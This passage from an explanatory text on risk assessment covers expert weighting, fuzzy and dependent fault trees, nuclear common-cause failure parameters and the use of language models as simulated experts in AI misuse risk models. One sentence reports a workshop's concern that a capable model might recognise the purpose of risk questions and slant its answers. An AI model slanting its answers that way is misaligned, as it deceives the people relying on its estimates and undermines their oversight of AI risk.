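$F_3$ is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* describes the score as a p-value for the hypothesis that the expert's probability statements were accurate. Roughly, it is the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance.

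An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use to anyone. The information score rewards narrow ones:

$$\text{Inf} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_{jk}}.$$

Here $r_{jk}$ is the fraction of the plausible range for question $j$ that the expert's interval $k$ covers. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts measure the range on a logarithmic scale. The expert's weight is the product Cal × Inf, or zero if Cal is below a chosen cutoff. Analysts then divide each weight by the total so the weights add up to one.

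Take two invented radar specialists who answer ten seed questions. On a typical question, for which the plausible range is 0 to 10 per cent, specialist A gives 1, 3 and 7 per cent. Specialist B gives 2, 2.5 and 3. If all their ranges have similar widths, they score as follows:

| | Specialist A | Specialist B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the lowest value | 1 | 2 |
| Between the lowest and the middle value | 4 | 3 |
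| Between the middle and the highest value | 4 | 2 |
| Above the highest value | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.014 |
| Information | 0.29 | 1.78 |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.025 |
| Share of the weight | 91% | 9% |

Half of the true answers fell outside B's ranges, compared with the one in ten expected for an accurate expert. B's ranges are far narrower than A's, but that doesn't make up for the errors. With a cutoff of 0.05, B would have no weight.

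The analyst then asks the experts how often the radar misses a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed, a rate nobody has measured. A gives 0.03, 0.10 and 0.30, and B gives 0.015, 0.02 and 0.03. The model mixes the two probability distributions in proportion to the experts' weights and takes the median of the mixture. With equal weights the median is 0.03, which gives a top-event probability of 0.00031. With the weights in the table it is about 0.09, which gives 0.00091, about three times as high.

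Performance weighting has a good record, although much of that record comes from testing the weights on the same seed questions that set them, which gives it an advantage. Colson and Cooke, in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared it with equal weighting in this way across 33 professional studies from 2006 to March 2015, and it did better in all but one. Cooke and colleagues compared the error of the combined medians with that of a plain average of the experts' own medians. Mixing the experts' distributions with equal weights improved on the plain average by 29 per cent, and mixing them with performance weights improved on it by 58 per cent. Half of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions, without scoring the experts.

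A true out-of-sample test would score the weights on the quantities the study was about, but Colson and Cooke write that this is rarely possible. Those quantities seldom become known, so researchers instead split the seed questions, calculate the weights from one part and test them on the rest. *Out-of-Sample Validation for Structured Expert Judgment of Asian Carp Establishment*, a study of whether two species of carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, found that the performance-weighted combination did somewhat worse on questions that were not used to calculate the weights, but still beat equal weighting. The out-of-sample evidence favours performance weighting, as the in-sample count does, but less strongly.

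The evidence for scoring experts at all is harder to dispute. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. A team that fills in the tree with a number from one respected specialist is therefore probably relying on someone who would fail a test of statistical accuracy.

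Skill on seed questions may not carry over to the question of interest. A seed question needs a measured answer, so it tends to concern common events. Someone who judges miss rates of a few per cent well may be unable to judge a brake failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The answers also go out of date when a learned component is retrained. A specialist who knew the old camera network's weaknesses could score highly on last year's trials and still be wrong about the retrained network.

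The calibration score also depends on the number of questions. If B had answered twenty questions and made errors in the same proportions, the score would have been about 0.0001 instead of 0.014. A score from ten questions therefore can't be compared with one from twenty, and splitting a short list in half makes bad experts look better. Good seed questions also take work to find, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. Even a perfect score would apply only to the numbers an expert gives, so specialist A may judge radar misses very well and still never have thought of the wet connector.

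### Carrying vague estimates through the tree

Fuzzy fault trees use fuzzy numbers in place of single probabilities, so they seem to address Lewis's complaint about understated uncertainty. Dang and colleagues made the calculation rigorous and fast in 2025, but they take the fuzzy probabilities of the basic events as given.

Suppose the analyst fully trusts 0.01 for the camera network's misses, and trust falls linearly to zero at 0.005 and 0.02. For the radar, trust peaks at 0.02 and falls to zero at 0.01 and 0.05. The brake's 0.00001 stays exact. To combine these, Dang and colleagues give each result the same trust as its least trusted input. If several sets of inputs lead to the same result, they use the set that gives it the most trust.

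Applying this rule directly would mean searching through every combination of inputs. A shortcut is available because raising the probability of a basic event never lowers that of the top event in such a tree. The analyst can pick a level of trust, find the lowest and highest inputs that reach it, and run the ordinary calculation twice:

| Trust at least | Camera network misses | Radar misses | Top event |
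|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00021 |
| 0.5 | 0.0075 to 0.015 | 0.015 to 0.035 | 0.00012 to 0.00054 |
| just above 0 | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.00006 to 0.00101 |

The range is lopsided, extending from less than a third of the central value to almost five times it. A reader who saw only the single figure 0.00021 would not guess this. Dang and colleagues show that any algorithm for ordinary fault trees will work for the repeated calculations, even when branches share events, so engineers can keep their existing software.

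None of this tests the estimates. If both specialists were badly wrong about the radar, the top-event probability would also be wrong, but the calculation would still assign it a degree of trust. The range also depends on the tree's other assumptions, including the independence of the basic events. If the radar misses 30 per cent of the pedestrians whom the camera network misses, the top-event probability is 0.00301, which is about three times the highest value in the table and a result to which the analyst would have given no trust.

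### Expert judgement in risk models for AI

Researchers have recently begun to build similar models for the harm that people could do with AI systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, the researchers estimate the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. A Bayesian network links these estimates to the hardest task that an AI system can solve in a set of hacking tests. The model therefore requires estimates of, for example, how much more often attackers would get into a small company's network if they had an AI system that could solve a particular task. No records show this, so the researchers asked experts.

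Nine of the 43 security specialists approached agreed to take part in the study, which covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. It used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn how the others answered and why, and then answer again. In each round, every expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them.

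Murray and colleagues had no true answers to check against, so they compared the experts with one another. They measured how far each expert's best guess lay from the group's average and how wide that expert's range was, because someone who knows that the others disagree ought to be less certain. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group and others hardly did. This tests consistency, so an expert who was confident, alone and right would do badly on it. Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that all nine experts might be far from the truth.

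The experts' answers also revealed more obvious problems. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value for attacks without AI, and apparently ignored that value. Another gave the same estimate for all the tasks linked to one quantity, regardless of their difficulty. Each model of attacks without AI also had only one expert reviewer, who saw it only when it was complete. Murray and colleagues note that this may have biased the reviewers towards the existing numbers. They advise against using their exact results for decisions at this stage.

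*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Jackson et al., 2025) relies more on a guided procedure. Assessors use a workbook to go through the hazards of an AI system and the ways each could lead to harm. They assign each hazard a band of risk and write down their assumptions and uncertainties, rather than deriving a probability from past failures. The systematic search for hazards mainly checks the assessment's structure. The written reasons give a second assessor something specific to dispute, but they don't show that the first assessor chose the right band.

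### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts answered for only one of the nine cyberattack models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the approach in full, says that one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare mix of skills. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five different security experts. One human specialist then checked all the answers for implausible ones.

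The ransomware scenario had both a human and a simulated panel, so their estimates could be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Their estimates of open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Because the model multiplies its factors, these gaps compound, and the two panels' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, and sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI system, contrary to their instructions. Before using the simulated experts, the researchers had tested whether their estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks and moved in a sensible direction when the attacker or the defences changed. Those tests can expose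 a bad estimator, but not one whose estimates are all wrong by the same factor.

Lorenz and Fritz came closer to Cooke's approach by asking questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-wrote the cyberattack study.) They took three published sets of hacking tests, hid one AI system's success rate and had a panel of five simulated experts estimate it from the other systems' results. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other systems gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers withheld the names of the systems and the tests, so the estimates depended on relevant knowledge.

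The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their best guesses. Depending on the test, the ranges contained the true value in 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated confidence intervals. If someone treated them as 90 per cent ranges, the simulated experts would look overconfident in the same way as specialist B. The usual doubt about seed questions also applies, perhaps with more force, because placing one AI system between others with known scores is much easier than predicting what criminals will do with it.

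Five roles played by one language model are not five independent experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, answers from different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, and answers from the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the panel had seen a summary of its answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A narrow final range from a panel that uses only one model therefore mostly reflects the consistency of that model's answers. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

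Simulated panels are easy to question again, which helped to find one error in the ransomware study. Both simulated panels put the ransom per attack below the level for attacks without AI. Their written reasoning showed that four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied the share of victims who pay (30 per cent) by the average payment (550,000 dollars), both given in the briefing. They started from the result, 165,000 dollars, although the question was about the victims who pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 per cent of the human median. A human panel can misread a question in the same way, but few projects can afford to bring the experts back.

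Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 specialists, also warn that a language model used to estimate the dangers of language models may share the blind spots of the system it is judging. A more capable model might recognise the purpose of the questions and slant its answers. Because human experts are so scarce, they don't want to rule out simulated ones, but they call for checks against evidence from outside the models.

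Evidence that could show whether the experts are right about a whole risk model mostly doesn't exist, because the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking single parts of a model instead. Some developers already run trials in which novices attempt a hacking task with and without an AI system, and the measured difference can be compared with the experts' estimate for that step. Jackson and colleagues also warn that a set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so its total is better read as a lower bound on the risk. Trials of individual steps would not change that, because they can't test an attack that the model leaves out.

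## What happens to the result when basic events fail together?

The braking system's figure of 0.00021 comes from multiplying two miss rates, 0.01 for the camera network and 0.02 for the radar. In the earlier examples, the result rose several times over when the radar missed more of the pedestrians whom the camera network had missed. One formula covers all these cases and shows that even weak dependence can make the product badly wrong.

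### The probability that both sensors miss

Let $C$ be 1 if the camera network misses a pedestrian and 0 if it doesn't, and define $R$ in the same way for the radar. Their miss rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The product $CR$ is 1 only if both sensors miss, so its average, $E[CR]$, is the probability of a joint miss. The covariance is the difference between this and the independent result:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(C,R) = E[CR] - p_1p_2.$$

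To get the error correlation $r$, divide the covariance by the standard deviations of $C$ and $R$, which are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Solving for the joint probability gives

$$P(C \wedge R) = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to two language models that accept the same false claim, but it holds for any two events.

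For the car, the square root is about 0.0139. If $r$ is 0.3, an invented value, the probability of a joint miss is 0.0002 + 0.3 × 0.0139, or about 0.0044, which is 22 times the probability if the misses were independent. The car then fails to brake on about one demand in 230, instead of one in 4,800.

| Error correlation | Radar's miss rate when the camera network has missed | Both miss | Top event |
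|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.0002 | 0.00021 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 0.0009 | 0.00091 |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| 0.3 | 44% | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| 0.70 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 more than quadruples the risk here. The independent term is the product of two small numbers, while the dependent term is roughly $r$ times the square root of that product, and the square root is far larger than the product itself. Better sensors increase the relative error from assuming independence. If engineers cut both miss rates to a tenth and $r$ stayed at 0.3, joint misses would fall about tenfold, not the hundredfold predicted under independence, and the independent figure would be too low by a factor of about 200.

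The table stops at 0.70 because two events with different probabilities can't have a correlation of 1. The joint probability always lies between the Fréchet bounds:

$$\max(0,\; p_1+p_2-1) \;\le\; P(C \wedge R) \;\le\; \min(p_1,p_2).$$

The upper bound holds because the sensors can't both miss more often than the better one misses. For the car, the bounds are 0 and 0.01, so assuming independence can overstate the probability of a joint miss by at most 0.0002 but understate it by as much as 0.0098. An analyst who knows nothing about the dependence could use the upper bound, which amounts to assuming that the radar never detects what the other sensor misses.

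### AND gates and OR gates

Positive dependence has the opposite effect at an OR gate, where the output probability is

$$P(C \vee R) = p_1 + p_2 - P(C \wedge R).$$

Suppose the car also has a parking assistant that needs both sensors, so it fails if either one misses. With the same miss rates, its failure probability is 0.0298 under independence and 0.0256 with $r = 0.3$, a fall of 14 per cent, because when both sensors miss at the same time the assistant fails only once. Even at the Fréchet bound its failure probability falls only to 0.02, whereas the failure probability at the AND gate can rise fiftyfold.

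As with the repeated failures that Boeing's engineers noticed in 1963, treating events that fail together as independent overestimates the probability of failure at an OR gate, which is safe, and underestimates it at an AND gate, which is dangerous. Fault trees represent backup equipment with AND gates, so the error is largest where designers rely on redundancy.

For three or more parts, the correlations between pairs do not determine the probability that all of them fail together. Suppose three parts each fail with probability 0.01, and each pair fails together with probability 0.001. The probability that all three fail could be anything from 0, if the third part never fails when the other two do, to 0.001, if it always does. An analyst therefore also needs a model of how many parts a shared cause disables.

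### Why redundant parts fail together

The simplest reason basic events occur together is a shared part, such as a power supply, which the analyst can draw as a separate basic event. A shared design flaw is harder to draw because it is inside each part. Two identical radars have the same blind spots, and even separately written programs can fail on the same inputs, since some inputs are hard for any programmer to handle.

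The environment can make otherwise unrelated parts fail together. Suppose 5 per cent of demands come in heavy rain, when the camera network misses 10 per cent of pedestrians and the radar misses 20 per cent. In other weather they miss about 0.53 and 1.05 per cent, so their overall miss rates are 0.01 and 0.02. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, the probability that both miss a pedestrian is 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.0053 × 0.0105, or about 0.00105. That is about five times the product of the overall rates, although neither sensor affects the other.

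Maintenance can make two parts fail together when a mechanic makes the same mistake on both, for example by misaligning the camera and the radar after replacing a bumper. One part's failure can also cause another's by increasing its load. If two pumps share the work of the brake and one stops, the other has to work harder and may soon fail as well.

Ma and Kvarfordt (2022), in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, counted the factors that linked the failed parts in common-cause failures at American nuclear plants between 1997 and 2020. Design was the most common factor, followed by maintenance and the environment. For complete failures of a whole group since 2006, the environment was the most common factor.

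In March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and its emergency diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami then flooded generators and switchgear that were supposed to back one another up, and three reactors melted down. Multiplying the generators' separate failure probabilities would have given a very small probability that they would all fail, without accounting for the height of the sea wall.

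A much smaller event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998 is closer to the problem of the camera and the radar. An electric motor drives some of the plant's auxiliary feedwater pumps and a steam turbine drives another, so that the loss of one power source doesn't stop them all. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, the packing that seals the shaft failed on both kinds of pump. The designers had used the same type of seal on both. Two sensors that work on different physical principles can likewise share a connector, a mounting bracket or a cleaning system.

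### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to put such causes into a fault tree. It splits a part's failure probability $Q$ into an independent share, $(1-\beta)Q$, and a common-cause share, $\beta Q$. The model assumes that a common cause fails every part in the group. Each part's basic event becomes an OR gate, and the same common-cause event appears under all of them:

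```
Channel A fails
└─ OR
   ├─ A fails on its own             (1 − β)Q
   └─ Common cause fails A and B     βQ

Channel B fails
└─ OR
   ├─ B fails on its own             (1 − β)Q
   └─ Common cause fails A and B     βQ
```

If two identical channels each have a failure probability of 0.001 and beta is 0.05, both fail with probability 0.00095² + 0.00005, or about 0.00005. Independence would give 0.000001, about one-fiftieth of that. The common cause is a minimal cut set with one member, so it contributes far more to the result than the pair of independent failures. For identical channels that rarely fail, beta is almost equal to the error correlation $r$.

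Adding a third channel lowers the failure probability by less than 2 per cent, to 0.00095³ + 0.00005. If the channels were independent, it would cut the probability by a factor of 1,000.

The beta-factor model partly assumes this conclusion, because it treats every common cause as disabling all three channels. The Multiple Greek Letter model adds a second parameter, gamma, for the probability that a cause shared by two parts also affects a third. If gamma were 0.5, adding the third channel would halve the result to about 0.000025. Whether the third channel is worth its price therefore depends on gamma, which can't be estimated from records of two-channel systems. The NRC says that plant owners have mostly replaced the beta-factor model with the Multiple Greek Letter model, but it still considers the beta-factor model useful where information is scarce.

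Neither model quite fits the camera and the radar. Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* that the standard models replace one assumption with another, that parts sharing a common cause all have the same failure probability. Here the camera network's failure probability is 0.01 and the radar's is 0.02. An analyst can avoid this problem by giving the shared event its own probability instead of a fraction of $Q$. For the car, a basic event called "something hides the pedestrian from both sensors", with a probability of about 0.0043, reproduces the result for $r = 0.3$, but someone still has to estimate that probability.

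### The alpha-factor model

The NRC's own plant models use alpha factors, which come directly from counts of failure events. For a group of $m$ parts, let $n_k$ be the number of events in which exactly $k$ of them failed. Then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} n_j}.$$

Suppose groups of three pumps had 100 failure events: 97 with one failed pump, two with two and one with all three. The alpha factors would be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. If $Q_t$ is the total failure probability of one part, the probability of a shared failure of $k$ particular parts is

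$$Q_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\binom{m-1}{k-1}}\,Q_t.$$

The binomial coefficient counts the combinations of $k$ parts that include a given part. In a group of three, each pump belongs to two pairs, so each pair gets half of $\alpha_2 Q_t$.

This formula applies when the plant tests the parts in turn. For parts tested together, Bäckström and colleagues multiply $Q_k$ by $k$ and divide it by $\sum_j j\alpha_j$. For a pair with an $\alpha_2$ of 0.0108, this almost doubles the probability of a shared failure, so an analyst who uses the right parameter in the wrong formula can be wrong by a factor of about two.

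The NRC works through an example with three emergency diesel generators, any one of which can supply enough power. Each fails to keep running with probability 0.0268. The fraction of failure events that affect two generators, $\alpha_2$, is 0.011, and the fraction that affect all three, $\alpha_3$, is 0.00348. The probability that all three fail independently is about 0.000018. Combinations that involve a common cause add 0.000105, about 85 per cent of the total, even though more than 98 per cent of failure events affect only one generator.

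If one generator has failed, the common-cause part of the probability that the other two also fail rises to 0.0039, about 37 times its earlier value, because the failure is evidence of a cause that the others may share. Planned maintenance is not evidence of such a cause, so the figure is only 0.00025 if the generator is out for that reason.

How to treat a successful test of the other two generators is disputed, or at least depends on the purpose of the analysis. When the NRC grades a past failure, it gives no credit for such a test. Even after one failure a shared cause is unlikely, so the remaining generators would normally pass, and treating the pass as proof that there was no shared cause would leave out a small but real risk. Bäckström and colleagues work for the company behind RiskSpectrum, whose live risk monitor excludes the common cause once the operator records a successful test.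 That seems reasonable for deciding whether to keep running today, but it would be a poor way to judge how dangerous last month's faulty maintenance was.

### Choosing the groups

These formulas don't determine which parts belong in a group, so analysts look for coupling factors, the shared features through which one cause can affect several parts. The American standard for nuclear risk models lists four to consider (service conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance) but not how to weigh them. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* acknowledges that there is no guidance on when a different manufacturer is reason enough to separate two otherwise similar parts. The people who build the NRC's models decide from experience, often without detailed information about the plant.

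The NRC now proposes grouping redundant parts if the model uses the same individual failure data for them. At one plant, the main diesel generators come from Fairbanks Morse and the backup from Caterpillar. The backup has its own failure data, so it stays out of the group. At another plant, the model uses the same data for generators from two manufacturers, so they stay together. The NRC concedes that leaving out the backup underestimates the risk, since all the generators may still share a maintenance team and a location.

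The rule makes models consistent, but it would work badly for the car. The camera network and the radar have different failure data, so the rule would put them in separate groups and their failure probabilities would again be multiplied as 0.01 × 0.02. The Sequoyah pumps present the same problem. The NRC recommends against modelling that kind of shared seal explicitly, because there are so few data that the extra event would add more uncertainty than insight. It tells analysts to treat the possible underestimate as an uncertainty instead. That may be sensible for a regulator with thousands of components to model, but it is harder to justify for a car maker with two sensors.

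Modellers must also decide how to group similar parts across neighbouring reactors. The NRC reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found only ten that affected similar parts at more than one unit of the same site. For now, it multiplies the shared-failure parameters across units by 0.1. For four generators at a two-unit plant, this lowers the probability that all four fail from 0.000046 to 0.0000046. One of the ten events, in April 2003, involved diesel generators and water strainers at both units of a plant in extreme environmental conditions. The NRC leaves that event out of its parameter estimates because it regards the failures as consequences of the conditions, so a model has to represent such conditions elsewhere.

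### How American regulators estimate the parameters

Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search plants' event reports for common-cause failures and code them into a database for the NRC. Ma and Kvarfordt list four conditions for including an event. At least two parts of the same system must fail or degrade. This must happen close enough in time to put the system's task in doubt. A single shared cause must have affected the parts through a coupling factor. And the cause must not be the failure of equipment outside the parts' defined boundaries, because the fault tree should already include that equipment.

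Many events are less clear-cut than a complete failure, so analysts describe each one with an impact vector. For a group of three parts, [0, 0, 1] means a shared cause made all three fail. If the parts only degraded, the analyst might enter [0.81, 0.18, 0.01], which divides the event's weight among one, two and three failures. Each vector depends on how badly the parts had degraded, how close together the failures came and how sure the analyst is that they shared a cause.

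The estimate then combines recent events with a prior, a starting estimate from a wider set of data. For a pair of parts of any type, the prior for $\alpha_2$, the share of double failures, is 0.0205, based on events from 1997 to 2015. This is about half the previous prior of 0.0407, which was based on events from 1991 to 2005.

Motor-driven pumps that fail to start show how the update works. The records from 2006 to 2020 contain four common-cause events and about 340 independent failures. After weighting and conversion to groups of two, they count as 1.35 double failures out of 146.3 events. The prior counts as 0.47 out of 22.9. Together they give

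$$\alpha_2 = \frac{0.47 + 1.35}{22.9 + 146.3} \approx 0.0108,$$

with a 90 per cent range from 0.0017 to 0.0262. The upper end is 15 times the lower one, even though this estimate pools pumps from every system and rests on fifteen years of records.

Values vary widely between components. The highest is 0.153, for extreme conditions that block travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. For turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps, the estimate for failure to start equals the prior, 0.0205, because only five plants have two or more such pumps and they recorded no failures of this kind. An earlier estimate was lower, at 0.0057, because it also counted independent failures at plants with a single pump, where a common-cause failure between pumps is impossible. Excluding those plants more than tripled the estimate without adding any new events.

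### Estimates by component and by cause

Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC have since calculated two alternatives to the general estimates. One uses a separate prior for each type of component. The other divides the events by cause, an idea that O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, developed at the University of Maryland. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, compare both with the general prior:

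| Division | Group | Prior mean compared with the general one |
|---|---|---|
| By component | Pumps, generators, other equipment | 40 to 70% lower |
| By component | Valves | 20 to 100% higher |
| By component | Strainers | two to three times higher |
| By cause | Fault inside the component | about 50% lower |
| By cause | Design | 40 to 80% higher |
| By cause | Environment | two to three times higher |
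| By cause | Human error | up to 25% lower |
| By cause | Other or unknown | about 80% lower |

Ma and colleagues prefer the estimates by component. The NRC already recommends them wherever common causes contribute much to the result, and plans to use them in its next update, scheduled for 2026 with data from 2011 to 2025. It generally advises against the estimates by cause, except to check how much the result could change.

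Part of the difficulty is that these estimates are based on past failures. A design flaw that almost always disables every part, but has rarely occurred, leaves hardly any trace in the records, so its estimated coupling will be too low.

The parameters are also becoming harder to estimate because common-cause events are becoming rarer. They fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and complete failures of a group fell from five a year to one every two years. Ma and colleagues warn that the current method may need replacing because too few events remain. The decline is good for the plants, but with less data, the prior and the choices behind it will count for more in each update.

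### Where judgement remains

Dividing events by cause requires someone to name the cause, which is harder than it sounds. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) repeats an example from the NRC's coding guide in which a pump fails because of high humidity. The humidity came from a steam leak, and it reached the controls because maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly. The database allows one cause, and coders usually enter the most immediate one, so this would count as an environmental failure, even though a plant trying to prevent another would probably start by improving its maintenance.

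Wishart and colleagues also compared the database's records of joint events with its records of the individual failures in those events, and found that the causes did not always match. In one case, the joint record listed a manufacturing error as the cause, while the record for one of the three failures listed age or wear.

The category for unknown causes contains two common-cause events and about 438 independent failures, so unknown causes appear very unlikely to affect two parts at once. Wishart and colleagues suspect that analysts investigate joint failures more carefully and so leave fewer of them without an identified cause.

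Dividing the data so finely also leaves little in each cell. About a quarter of the estimates by cause have an error factor (the upper end of the range divided by the median) above 20, and for 5 per cent of them it exceeds 10,000. Although events have been collected for forty years, Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20 and, where a model still needs a value, obtain it another way, such as expert elicitation.

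Wishart, Kiper and Beckton also want to remove failures caused by extreme environmental stress, for which $\alpha_2$ is 0.219, and model them as consequences of the storm or debris that caused them. The industry has an interest in lower parameters, and Wishart works for its research institute, EPRI, while Kiper and Beckton work for the reactor maker Westinghouse. Still, the proposal makes sense as long as someone models the storm or debris. If nobody does, removing the failures lowers the calculated risk but not the actual risk.

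### Modelling the dependence directly

Common-cause parameters describe how often parts fail together, but not how it happens. They are a poor fit when one part fails and the survivor takes on its load, because the order of events then matters. Suppose two brake pumps share the work, each failing at a rate of 0.001 per hour, and the survivor's rate rises to 0.005 per hour once it works alone. If neither pump is repaired, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.0001 that both fail within ten hours. A Markov model with three states (both working, one working, none working) gives 0.0005, about five times as much. The model needs one extra input, the failure rate under full load, which usually can't be estimated from records of pumps that share the work.

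A dynamic fault tree handles such cases with special gates. Its inputs are failure rates over time, the order in which parts take over, and a spare's failure rates on standby and in use. The gates are convenient as long as one of them matches how the system behaves.

A Bayesian network can represent dependent failures in its probability tables, without special gates. With $r = 0.3$, the radar's table would give a miss rate of 44 per cent when the camera network has missed and 1.6 per cent when it hasn't. But an event that depends on several others needs a probability for every combination of their states, so five two-state causes require 32 entries. Few of those combinations will have occurred often enough to provide a reliable estimate from data.

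Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, extend a method they call Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory. The method keeps the ordinary fault tree and uses other models only for the parts that depend on one another. The analyst first divides the basic events into dependency groups, which are sets of events linked directly or indirectly to one another and to nothing outside the set. For the car, the camera network and the radar form one group, and the brake is independent.

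Each group then needs a joint probability for every combination of its events. With $r = 0.3$, the sensors have four:

| | Radar misses | Radar detects |
|---|---|---|
| Camera network misses | 0.0044 | 0.0056 |
| Camera network detects | 0.0156 | 0.9744 |

The joint probabilities of basic events that fail together can come straight from data. Where data are missing, the analyst builds a small model of the group, such as a Markov model or a Petri net. A Petri net represents changes of state by moving tokens around a diagram, and it can handle failure rates that change over time.

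Software next converts the fault tree into a binary decision diagram, which branches on one event at a time until the outcome is certain. Three paths lead to a failure to brake:

- Both sensors miss: 0.0044.
- The camera network misses, the radar detects and the brake fails: 0.0056 × 0.00001.
- The camera network detects and the brake fails: 0.99 × 0.00001.

The calculation uses the joint probability for events in the same dependency group and multiplies probabilities between groups as usual. The third path involves only one of the two sensors, so the program adds the two entries in the lower row of the table to get 0.99. The total is 0.0044, as before.

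The 2025 extension applies the same idea higher up the tree. If one set of pumps and valves is on standby for another, the analyst can summarise each set as one event with its own failure and repair behaviour, and model the dependence between the two events. If two fault trees share components, the analyst calculates both trees for each possible state of those components, multiplies the two results, weights each product by the probability of that state and adds up the weighted products. The rain example above used the same method, with the weather in place of a component.

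Tolo and Andrews demonstrate the procedure on abstract trees rather than on data from a plant. It lets engineers keep their existing trees and compare the results with and without a dependence, which shows whether that dependence is worth modelling. But the joint table doubles in size with each event added to a group, so the method works best when the groups are small.

| Method | Input needed beyond each part's own failure probability |
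|---|---|
| Joint-probability formula | The error correlation of the two events |
| Beta factor | The fraction of failures that come from shared causes |
| Alpha factors | Counts of events by number of failed parts, and the testing scheme |
| Dynamic fault tree | Failure rates over time, the order of takeover, and rates for waiting and working spares |
| Bayesian network | A probability for each event under every combination of its causes |
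| Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory | Joint probabilities for each dependency group, from data or a small model |

For the braking system, every row of that table depends on how often the radar misses a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed. Unlike a nuclear plant operator, a car maker can count this directly, because sensor misses are fairly common. A correlation of 0.3 would produce about 44 joint misses in 10,000 shared demands, instead of the two expected under independence, so even a rough test would reveal it. But the test has to include the conditions that make both sensors likely to miss. In the rain example, a test on dry days alone would find about one joint miss in 18,000 demands, as independence predicts, and would not detect the dependence that rain causes.

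## Do separately written programs fail independently?

The braking system's controller is the program that decides whether to send the brake command. A second copy would not protect against a programming mistake, because it would contain the same mistake. The car maker could have a second team write its own program from the same specification, without talking to the first team. The car would then brake if either program sent the command. In the fault tree, the two programs' failures are inputs to an AND gate. If each program fails on one demand in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million.

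Engineers call this N-version programming, and with three or more versions they usually let the majority decide. One of its originators, Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, expected that people working separately would make different mistakes, so their programs' errors would be uncorrelated. If so, a vote among fairly ordinary programs would be extremely reliable.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

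By 1986, Airbus was using two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. That year, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson statistically tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They chose a simplified anti-missile system as the programming task. The system reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor based on 15 conditions, such as whether a set of reflections fits inside a circle of a given radius.

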